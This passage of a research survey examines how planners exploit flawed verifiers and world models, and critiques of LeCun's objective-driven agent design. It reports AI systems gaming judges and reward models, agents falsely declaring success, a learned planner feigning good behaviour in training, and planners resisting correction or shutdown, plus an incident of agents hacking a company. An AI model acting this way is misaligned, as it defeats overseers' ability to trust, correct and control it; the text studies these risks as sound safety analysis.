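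Their remedy resembles MOPO's uncertainty penalty. They trained another network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted a multiple of this network's error from the reward so that unusual answers scored lower. Choosing among 512 answers this way gave accuracies of 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. Ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer gave 80.3% and 22.1%, so the reward model lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard even with the penalty. Novelty tests had failed on the robot plans because the predicted states looked ordinary, whereas here the answers themselves were unusual.

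A small calculation shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank in the verifier's ordering, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 5% are answers that fool the verifier and are worth nothing. The chance that all N answers rank below x is x^N, so the winner's expected quality is

$$\int_0^{0.95} x \cdot N x^{N-1}\, dx = \frac{N}{N+1}\, 0.95^{\,N+1}.$$

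That comes to 0.45 for one answer, 0.62 for four, 0.39 for 16 and 0.04 for 64. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in only one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to keep rising, as it would with a good enough verifier. If there is a peak, engineers can find it, but they need a sample of answers whose true quality they know.

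### Scoring unfinished work

Beam search uses the verifier more often, scoring partial solutions after each step of reasoning and extending only the few best. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with a small mathematics model and a verifier trained on mathematical reasoning.

| Test | One attempt | Beam search, scored by step |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% |
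| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2% | 38.0% |

Search improved results in mathematics but worsened them in every other area tested, even though it generated about 34 times as much text as a single attempt. In a smaller test on ScienceQA, accuracy started to fall once the beam width reached about three.

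Besides having trouble with unfamiliar subjects, this verifier judged steps only by whether they were correct, so it could favor steps that made no progress, such as restating the question. When Fadeeva and colleagues instead scored partial solutions by their estimated chance of ending in the right answer, beam search reached 64.8% on ScienceQA. Singh's repair of the TwoRoom planner similarly changed the objective but not the search. Fadeeva and colleagues' own method uses both scores and relies less on either. It accepts proposed steps at random, with better odds for higher scores, then takes a majority vote over five finished solutions, and it reached 70.3%.

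Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on how many candidates a search should compare. They assume one correct candidate whose quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and a scorer whose errors have a standard deviation of σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from its error. This gain exceeds Δ once n passes

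$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is below three candidates if Δ equals σ and 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modestly better scorer allows a much larger search. The paper's experiments also show that the scorer matters. Widening the beam from one to four lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 5.4 points when the score was the model's own confidence in its text, but raised it by 6.2 points when a trained step verifier supplied the score.

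But the formula can't fully explain that loss. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the correct candidate is still at least as likely as any other to score highest, so choosing by score can't be worse than choosing at random. Accuracy can fall below that of a single attempt only if the scorer favours some wrong answers. A model's confidence plausibly does this, because fluent text raises it whether or not the reasoning is sound.

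Other studies found that search did worse than simpler methods. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On GSM8K, search guided by a step verifier was over 20 points ahead with one attempt but about 5 points behind with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined with another kind of verifier, the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. The comparison somewhat favors independent attempts, because someone still has to pick the right answer out of 32. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), a small study of 23 problems, required the system to pick an answer, and tree search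 still failed to beat best-of-N. The verifier's scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

### Judges that share their mistakes

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers usually makes accuracy level off instead of fall. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, the verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the system submits a random accepted answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of success after N attempts is

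$$\frac{p\tau}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = p\tau + (1-p)f.$$

A language-model judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93.1% of right answers to MATH-500 problems and 50.7% of wrong ones. If a generator gets a problem right 30% of the time and retries until such a judge accepts an answer, it succeeds 28% of the time with one attempt and 43% with up to four. More attempts can't raise this above 44%, even though 16 attempts would almost always include a right answer.

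Adding judges barely helped on these problems, because a third of the wrong answers were misjudged by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one raised success by up to 4.8 points. Iyengar also found that better generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. On a set of programming problems, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from an early model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Engineers who replace the generator therefore need to test the verifier again.

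Verifiers are still worth using. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of every agent on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, and found that a perfect verifier could have picked a successful attempt for 98.9% of the tasks. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a web-research agent that only searched needed about 560 more tool calls to raise its accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%. Adding a verifier raised accuracy faster.

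A model trained against a verifier can learn the verifier's weaknesses, whereas a search has to find them again each time. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for digital assistants, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs until the language-model judge accepted them. Adding a check on style stopped this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that they exploited verifiers that tended to accept too much, while verifiers that tended to reject too much only weakened the training.

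### Symbolic planners and the translation problem

A sound symbolic planner returns only plans that reach the stated goal under the stated rules. It doesn't use a learned score to choose plans, so a longer search can't exploit one. LLM-Modulo relies on this guarantee. Its advocates hold that language models can't reliably plan or check plans by themselves, but are good sources of rough knowledge and candidate plans. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports their argument that many claimed successes came from tasks whose parts don't interfere with one another, or from people who kept prompting until they liked the plan.

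The claim about planning has held up less well than the claim about guarantees. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, reported that better prompting let language models without outside help beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. A sound checker remains useful because a model that plans well can still make mistakes that the checker would catch.

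But the guarantee covers only the formal problem, which the language model wrote. Some translation errors are easy to notice. If the translation puts B on top of A, B already counts as clear, so the planner returns an empty plan, the robot does nothing, and somebody investigates. If the translation leaves out the condition that C must stay clear, nothing looks wrong. The planner returns a valid plan, the checker approves it, and the robot may crush the cake. A stronger planner would make the same choice, and checking the plan against the same formal goal again would not catch the error.

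One response is to have language models write more of the checks, but the checks they write tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested agents on writing programs that check solutions to a task. In all 36 configurations, the checkers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected everything, often because the agent had added requirements that weren't in the task. If a robot's checker rejects every plan, the robot does nothing and its owner soon notices the problem. A checker that is missing a requirement is more dangerous because the robot appears to be working.

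### World models written as code

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program that computes the legal moves, the result of each move and the players' rewards. Every recorded move became an automatic test, and the model revised its program until it passed all the tests or the budget ran out. A standard Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

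The resulting player beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all five games where both players see everything. It also played about as well as the same search using the true rules. It beat or matched Gemini in four of five games with hidden information. One of those four was gin rummy, where the program still got roughly a quarter of the test moves wrong after 500 calls to the language model. Gemini was a very weak opponent in that game and often forfeited.

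The search sometimes stops before the game ends and needs a value function to score the position, which the language model also wrote as code. The recorded games show what each move did but not how good a position was, so there was nothing to test these functions against. Lehrach and colleagues had the model write several and kept the one that won a tournament. People can at least read such a function, unlike MuZero's.

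A world model written as a program can pass all its tests and still cause a planner to lose. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) used a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the rule, and nine passed all their tests. Counting draws as half a win, search using those nine scored 34.5% against search using the true rules, compared with about 50% for an even match.

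Random tests often miss a rare rule. If a rule matters in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that N games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. With *r* at 2.5%, that is 36% for 40 games and 0.6% for 200. Aguilar Martín also tried to repair the programs by showing the model example positions where the rule applied, but the model never inferred the rule. It reliably encoded only what the description stated. With the full rules, all 20 programs passed and the search won 47.1% of its games.

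The missing rule determines who wins, so the error was in the objective as much as in the world model. Programs of this kind contain both. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the function that returns the payoffs alongside the one that applies a move, and the language model writes all the functions. People can therefore read the search's objective, but somebody still has to compare it with what the users meant.

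Readable code makes that comparison easier and repairs more precise. Once people find the missing rule, they can add a few lines, whereas correcting DINO-WM's movement error took further training. Engineers can also test such a program exhaustively if the game is small. Aguilar Martín checked one for tic-tac-toe on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. Trike, another of the games, has more than 3 million positions, so the choice of tests matters there. In a hidden-information game built for the purpose, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. However, all these tests compare the program with the true game, and a household robot has no complete set of rules for its kitchen to use in such a comparison.

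### Goals stated in language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the best-known case that such systems are easier to align, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Their language agents call a language model repeatedly to form plans, and store their goals and beliefs as readable text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this helps with reward misspecification, because people can state a goal in English instead of devising a numerical reward; with goal misgeneralization, because the agent reads its goal, so training doesn't have to instil it; and with uninterpretability, because anyone can read the plan.

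This is a serious answer to the pointers problem from the opening section, since a language model can use the phrase "keep the patient well" much as people do. It also brings much unstated knowledge to the request, so it might spare the cake when a formal planner wouldn't. Seth Herd adds in *Natural language alignment* that "there are now literally agents pursuing goals stated in English", so people can no longer claim to have no idea how to get an AI to do what they want.

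A learned model scores the plans using its own reading of the sentence, and often the same model also proposes the plans and predicts their results. If it takes "free box B" to mean "empty box B", it will propose emptying the box, predict that the box ends up empty, and give the plan a high score, and nothing in the loop catches the mistake. A defender could reply that the stored text needn't have exactly its ordinary meaning, so long as people can work out what it means to the agent. The two meanings are probably close for everyday requests, but it is hard to find the exceptions before a search does.

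Agents are also unreliable at judging whether they have carried out the text's instructions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' own statements with programmatic checks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps, agents declared success in 75.8% of their failures. In a telecom test where the simulated user could check the result independently, the share was only 3%. Iyengar found many wrong answers that most of the eight judges accepted, which suggests that an independent check of the facts may help more than using a different language model as the judge.

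A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay on the Alignment Forum raised the concern that an attack on the underlying model could affect every part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is also most convincing for a model that mainly learned to predict text and then received a goal in its instructions. Developers now also train agents with rewards for completing tasks, which could instil something other than the stated goal. The agent in the Gaia2 experiment received its tasks in plain English but still learned to overwhelm the judge.

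### How much planning remains outside the model

It is hard to tell from published research how much, if at all, the leading agents of 2026 use an external planner. Much of the planning that RAP assigned to a tree search now happens in the model's written reasoning, where it lists options, checks them and revises its plan. Sel and colleagues showed that this approach was already competitive on standard planning puzzles by early 2025. By the definitions in the opening section, such an agent is closer to a model-free policy than to an explicit planner, because the stated goal is another input to a trained network. Its reasoning is easier to read than the Sokoban agent's activations, but the text may not include everything that influenced the action.

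The clearest remaining form of search outside the model is choosing between finished attempts. In one of Iyengar's data sets, a software agent tried to fix each of 492 reported bugs 22 times, and a language model acting as a verifier estimated how likely each fix was to be right. With a single attempt per bug, submitting only fixes rated above 50% lowered the share of solved bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to submit. Strict filtering became worthwhile at about four attempts per bug.

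This kind of search needs no world model because it compares attempts the agent has already made. That avoids model exploitation, but not verifier errors. It works for software because an agent can try 22 fixes in separate copies of a program and discard 21. An agent that sends emails or moves boxes can't do this, so it has to choose before it acts.

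## LeCun's objective-driven architecture and the dispute over its cost module

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that AI systems should predict the results of their actions before they act. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which develops world models. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a complete agent built around an explicit planner and a hard-wired objective. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole agent, so the dispute over its safety is mostly about a proposed design.

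### How the agent would choose an action

A perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. A memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Low scores are good in this design, so the planner minimizes. The cost of a state *s* is

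$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The first sum is the intrinsic cost, which programmers write and training can't change. LeCun suggests terms for electrical or heat damage, low battery and curiosity, and terms that reward the agent for being with people or seeing them happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds terms for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints. The second sum is the trainable critic, a value function that estimates future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*.

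The actor adds up the cost over the predicted states, then adjusts the actions to lower the total, for example by following gradients back through the world model. It executes the first action or two and plans again. LeCun calls this Mode 2. In Mode 1, which is faster, a learned policy picks an action directly, without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this policy to imitate the planner's choices.

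To train the critic, the agent stores each state with its intrinsic cost, then adjusts the critic to reduce the error

$$\big\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \big\|^2,$$

so that the critic learns to predict, from the state at time τ, the cost recorded δ steps later. The stored states can be real ones or ones the world model imagined while planning. A mistake in the world model can therefore end up in the critic's training data.

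In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the objective into a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable and meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, at every level of a hierarchical plan. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level reduces the distance to Paris and sets a subtask of reaching the airport, while lower levels work out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails would apply to both the choice of route and how the agent crosses the street.

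A guardrail can be outweighed if it is a penalty rather than a strict limit. Suppose a delivery robot picks the route with the fewest points, where each minute adds 1 point and passing close to people adds 3. It would choose a crowded 6-minute route, which scores 9, over a clear 10-minute route, which scores 10. Doubling the guardrail's weight raises the crowded route's score to 12, so the robot would take the clear route, but if the clear route took 20 minutes, it would go through the crowd again. The 2022 equations describe penalties of this kind, and they let the configurator lower the weight on any of them. A strict limit would reject the crowded route however long the alternative took, although the robot might then find no acceptable plan.

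### The case that it would be safe

LeCun's safety claim began partly as a criticism of large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the 2024 lecture, LeCun argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. If *e* is 1%, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that such models were "not controllable" without a major redesign. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and it has held up poorly. JRJ's *Turing Award Winner Yann LeCun* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that LeCun acknowledged in October 2026 that AI can prove mathematical theorems.

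A better argument doesn't depend on this formula. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that developers can fine-tune a language model on common questions, but the training will always miss some unusual ones. An objective-driven agent would calculate its guardrail costs afresh for every plan, including plans for situations nobody had anticipated. In this sense the lecture promised systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

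LeCun restated the claim on LinkedIn in August 2025. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he would hardwire AI systems to act only to achieve goals set by people, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

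In its strongest form, the claim allows engineers to get the cost wrong at first. They would start with weak agents in limited settings, watch how the agents fail, and add or tighten guardrails, each of which they could test separately. They would also have less to specify than if they programmed the behaviour itself, and the agent could find another way to meet the objective when conditions changed. In the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, Park Ji-eun (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. LeCun added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly become able to rule humanity.

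Two repairs from earlier sections support this. Wang penalized coming close to obstacles, and Tseng and colleagues penalized stalling in Go. Both repairs were quick because people could state exactly what the rule should be.

However, the 2022 paper requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Engineers would therefore have to make their improvements between versions. That works well if a flawed version does limited damage and people can replace it, both of which aircraft designers can usually rely on.

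In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (October 2026), Forlini asked LeCun about recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun replied, and blamed badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them). Better containment would probably have prevented that incident. But LeCun's critics also expect a flawed cost module to produce agents that do exactly what they have been asked to do, with results their designers never wanted.

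### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Its website describes agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare. The website doesn't specify any guardrails or report tests of them, which may be because the company is young. According to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company isn't expected to have a product to sell for around five years.

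The closest public evidence comes from planners that use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's preferred kind of world model, which predicts abstract features instead of pixels. In tests by Tian and colleagues, nearly all the failing plans on the Wall task led to predicted states that looked ordinary. A guardrail that checked those states would presumably have passed the plans too, because the plans wouldn't actually have produced the states it was checking.

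### Drives with unwanted side effects

The most detailed critique comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies designs modelled on the brain and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but says someone would first have to work out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues that the 2022 paper's suggestions would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

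Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent with a cost for low battery has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If it predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, plans that give it control over its power supply will score better. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different goals will find many of the same things useful, such as resources, influence and staying switched on.

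Byrnes argues that removing those three drives would not solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all and ordinary goals have the same side effect. An agent that only wants to design a better solar cell will also do better with more resources and without interruptions. People have these drives too and still make good colleagues, but they also have kindness and a respect for norms, which programmers would have to build into an agent separately.

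LeCun's later division into a task and guardrails relies less on animal-like drives, so it partly answers the objection about hunger and pain, but it doesn't help much with the solar cell. Curiosity may also be a bigger problem than Byrnes suggests. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes it as taking actions whose results the model can't yet predict reliably, as babies do when they throw toys from a highchair. A cost that rewards this will lead the planner into situations where its world model is least accurate. The guardrails depend on the same model's predictions, so they will also be least reliable in those situations. Engineers could restrict such experiments to safe settings, but the world model would then remain inaccurate in dangerous ones.

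### Nobody knows how to write kindness

The 2022 paper has only a few phrases about kindness, so Byrnes guesses how engineers would implement them. In his version, people watch video recorded by the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into a single score, with pain counting against it. They then train a network to predict the score and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

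With equal weights, a pleasant family dinner might get 8, 7, 10 and 2 on the first four questions and 1 for pain, which is subtracted, for a total of 26. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they constantly thank it. This would score 10 on each of the first four questions and 1 for pain, for a total of 39, the highest possible. The example is deliberately extreme, and Byrnes doesn't claim that a robot would do precisely this, but nothing in the score rules it out, even though each question sounds reasonable.

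Adding a question about whether people consented would not address Byrnes's more general objection that the agent depends on two learned predictions in situations unlike its training data. The frozen network has to extend the human ratings to new scenes, and the critic has to extend past costs to new plans. Byrnes relates these problems to outer and inner alignment respectively.

Both predictions also have to stay accurate while the agent searches for better scores, because that search can find their errors. An agent that got good scores from watching films of happy people might edit its own films and find that some odd visual texture raises the score further. Similarly, if the critic badly underestimates the cost of one strange plan out of thousands, the planner is likely to choose that plan. Byrnes remarks that what people would call exploiting an error would look to the agent like a clever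 solution.

Freezing the rating network doesn't protect it from this. The cyclic adversary was trained against a frozen KataGo, and retraining KataGo afterwards didn't stop new adversaries from winning. This is some evidence for Byrnes's view that engineers can't simply patch a learned cost whenever they notice a failure. In today's systems, though, a planner's search through its own options is usually much less thorough than such an attack.

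A penalty for unfamiliar plans might help, as it did in some of the robot experiments. Byrnes thinks the idea is promising but doesn't know how to make it work, because the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. That restriction might be acceptable for a household robot, but not for an AI scientist, whose job is to find things that nobody has tried.

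Much of the disagreement is about when people need a solution. LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails as the agents improve. Byrnes compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species and leaving for later the question of whether it will care about people. If researchers learn how to make such agents capable before they learn how to make them kind, anyone could use that knowledge to build capable agents that are not kind. Byrnes would therefore pause the rest of the research programme until someone solves the cost problem. That seems too strong for a robot that loads dishwashers, because an engineer can see it fail and switch it off. It is more reasonable for an agent that could predict the engineer's reaction and plan around it.

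### Could the world model contain another planner?

In all of these examples, the world model, critic and planner work as designed, but the result is harmful. Byrnes calls this the central way for such a system to fail.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised a different worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that performs well, and a network can do this by planning on its own. That inner planner's goal might match the intended one only on the training data. In the worst case, it would understand that it was in training and behave well to avoid being changed. If such a planner formed inside a world model, it could bias the predictions so that the outer planner chose actions that served the inner planner's goal. Inspecting the written objective would not reveal the problem.

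Byrnes thinks this is quite unlikely in agents with separate world models and critics, and that engineers could effectively guard against it. Training on recordings penalizes a world model for every false prediction about them, so an inner planner would need to predict accurately wherever its predictions could be checked against the data. The model does need to predict what people with plans will do, which is different from pursuing those plans itself.

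A commenter on Byrnes's essay agreed that some versions of a planner inside the world model are unlikely, but thought the module labels were misleading. In their view, the actor and critic both probably contain some world knowledge and planning ability. The critic may fail to learn the true future cost, and the actor may learn to maximize something other than the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues found nearly this combination in CoinRun, where the critic valued the end wall and the actor ran past it. The world models that Nam and colleagues tested had apparently absorbed some of the goal of the experts who produced their data, although this was a bias in prediction, not an inner planner.

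None of the experiments in earlier sections found a planner inside a world model working against the outer planner. The evidence of learned planning comes from policies, such as the Sokoban agents and Leela's policy network. LeCun's agent also has a policy, which acts in Mode 1, and it seems more likely than the world model to contain such a planner. It learns by imitating a planner, so training rewards it for planning internally, and the cost module doesn't check its actions. Even if it contains no planner, it could misgeneralize as an ordinary policy does. Engineers could run the guardrails on its actions before the robot carries them out, but that would lose some of the time Mode 1 saves.

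### What a fixed cost refers to

An immutable cost also has a problem that doesn't involve a search for errors, because the cost module reads the state that the perception module and world model supply, and both keep learning. When another commenter pointed out that the cost would read these internal variables rather than raw video, Byrnes asked how the cost could stay fixed while the variables changed.

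Suppose a robot's state includes the distance to the nearest person and the speed of its arm. LeCun's rule about the kitchen knife could then be a guardrail that adds a cost of 10 whenever the person is less than 1 metre away and the arm is moving faster than 1 metre per second. If a person is half a metre away and the arm is moving at 2 metres per second, the guardrail adds 10 to the cost.

Engineers then retrain the perception module and world model on new data, and the two numbers happen to come out in the opposite order. The world model has learned the new order too, so its predictions are as accurate as before and the usual test shows no problem. But the same scene is now (2, 0.5), and the guardrail's code hasn't changed. It still treats the first number as distance and the second as speed, so it computes the result for a person two metres away and a slow arm, and adds nothing.

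A real network would spread this information over hundreds of numbers and shift it gradually, making the fault harder to notice. Engineers could fit a new decoder to labelled scenes after each update, but the guardrail would depend on a part that keeps learning. They could also freeze the perception module, but this would stop the agent from learning to recognize anything new. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed letting the most abstract parts of the world model change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and monitoring tools could keep up.

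A more practical solution for simple guardrails is to require the world model to predict a few physical measurements along with its abstract features, and to base the guardrails on those measurements. Wang's successful penalty used predicted lidar distances, and a distance in metres means the same thing after retraining. The predictions may still be wrong, but they will be of the right quantities.

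That doesn't work for ideas with no sensor of their own. Suppose the robot's model originally had one feature for "person nearby", and further training splits it into people in the room and people on a video call. The old rule doesn't specify which of the two it applies to. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal refers to things in its old model of the world, and the new model may have no exact equivalent. De Blanc looked at ways to translate the goal automatically, by matching old states to new ones that respond similarly to the agent's actions. But a robot that had mostly dealt with people by talking to them might match "person" to the caller on the screen, who answers, and not to the child asleep on the sofa.

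An engineer would get that case right at once, but John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the difficulty also applies to the engineers' own ideas. People care about things in their own mental models, such as a friend's happiness, and an AI could predict the world accurately with a model that contains no matching variable. Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed. A single state could represent either fact or both, so the people labelling states for an empathy guardrail would need to know what each state represents before judging whether it was good.

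JEPA may add to this difficulty because it is designed to drop details it can't predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law in physics, which ignores the movements of individual molecules. Most such details don't matter, but some do, such as whether a child will run out from behind a parked car. A guardrail can't respond to that possibility if the features leave it out. The 2024 design allows for uncertainty by having the planner consider several possible futures and plan for the worst, but this helps only if one of those futures includes the child.

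### What the separate parts make easier

Byrnes still thinks the architecture has advantages for safety research. Even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion unreadable numbers, engineers know where each module is stored, what it is for and how training updates it.

This allows tests that are harder on a single network. Engineers can give the same world model a different objective, or show the critic a set of chosen states, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun. Byrnes adds that if people could interpret the critic well enough, they could compare its evaluations directly with what they intended, and wouldn't need the intrinsic cost to be perfect. Nobody can yet do this for a critic that evaluates complicated plans. The commenter's warning also applies, since calling a network the critic doesn't reveal everything it has learned.

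### Judging plans by the current objective

A written objective may also reduce the incentive for *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that calculates its reward. Bill Hibbard made an early version of this argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues developed it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A cleaning robot that earns a point for each clean room can illustrate the argument.

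Suppose the robot could clean three rooms, or could spend the time rewriting its scoring program to report 100 points. A planner that tries to maximize the future reward signal adds up

$$\sum_t R_t(s_t),$$

where R_t is whatever scoring program is installed at time *t*. It predicts 3 points for cleaning and 100 for rewriting the program, so it rewrites the program.

A planner that judges plans by its current objective instead adds up

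$$\sum_t R_0(s_t),$$

where R₀ is the program installed now, when the planner is choosing. Cleaning still scores 3. After the rewrite, the predicted house has no clean rooms, and by the present program that is worth nothing. The new program would report 100 points, but the planner never uses it to compare the plans. So the robot cleans, without anybody having written a rule against tampering.

LeCun's planner works in this second way, because it applies its current cost module to predicted states. This gives it an advantage over an agent that plans to receive a high signal, but that advantage has several limits.

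The planner may still interfere with the scoring program's input. If the robot's state represents only the dirt sensor's reading, a covered sensor looks the same as a clean house, and covering it is quicker than cleaning. The robot gains nothing by covering the sensor if its state represents the dirt itself. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with the input as a separate problem from tampering with the program. The film-editing robot in Byrnes's example has found a similar shortcut, since its current objective does rate the films highly.

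The critic can also bring the reward signal back into planning, because it learns from recorded costs. If a fault or an accident once made the cost module record very low values, the critic may learn that such situations are good. The planner would then steer toward them whenever they lay beyond its search horizon, even though it never planned to tamper.

A planner that judges everything by its current objective may also resist correction. Suppose the owner intends to switch the robot to watering plants after it has cleaned one room. If the robot predicts the switch, blocking it scores better by the current objective, because three rooms get cleaned instead of one. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids this problem by planning as though its objective will never change. It then has no reason to cause or prevent a change.

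LeCun's planner may already do this to some extent, because it compares fixed sequences of actions on the assumption that it will carry them out, so a later change of objective doesn't appear in the calculation. But a shutdown can affect the calculation, because a world model can learn from experience that the motors stop responding after someone presses the off switch. Plans that keep the switch out of reach would then lead to more clean rooms.

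## Proposals to verify plans against a world model and a specification

LeCun's guardrails rely on the predictions of a learned world model, so a dangerous plan can pass them if a prediction is false. Other researchers divide the system into similar parts but want people or programs to check more of them before the system acts. Some would prove that a plan is safe according to a written world model. Yoshua Bengio would instead train a predictor to block risky actions.

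### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it won't. The AI that proposes actions can be a neural network that people can't interpret, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

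Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, so that there is nothing to gain from further optimization. A planner that maximizes a score, by contrast, always favors a plan that scores higher, which is how the cross-entropy method finds its model's errors.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

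| Part | Bottom of the scale | Some levels in between | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets; 4: formal logic with learned components for human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
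| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures; 9: a sound limit on the chance of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The robot-control models that Tian and colleagues tested are at level 1 on this scale. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

### A bound, and a hazard it misses

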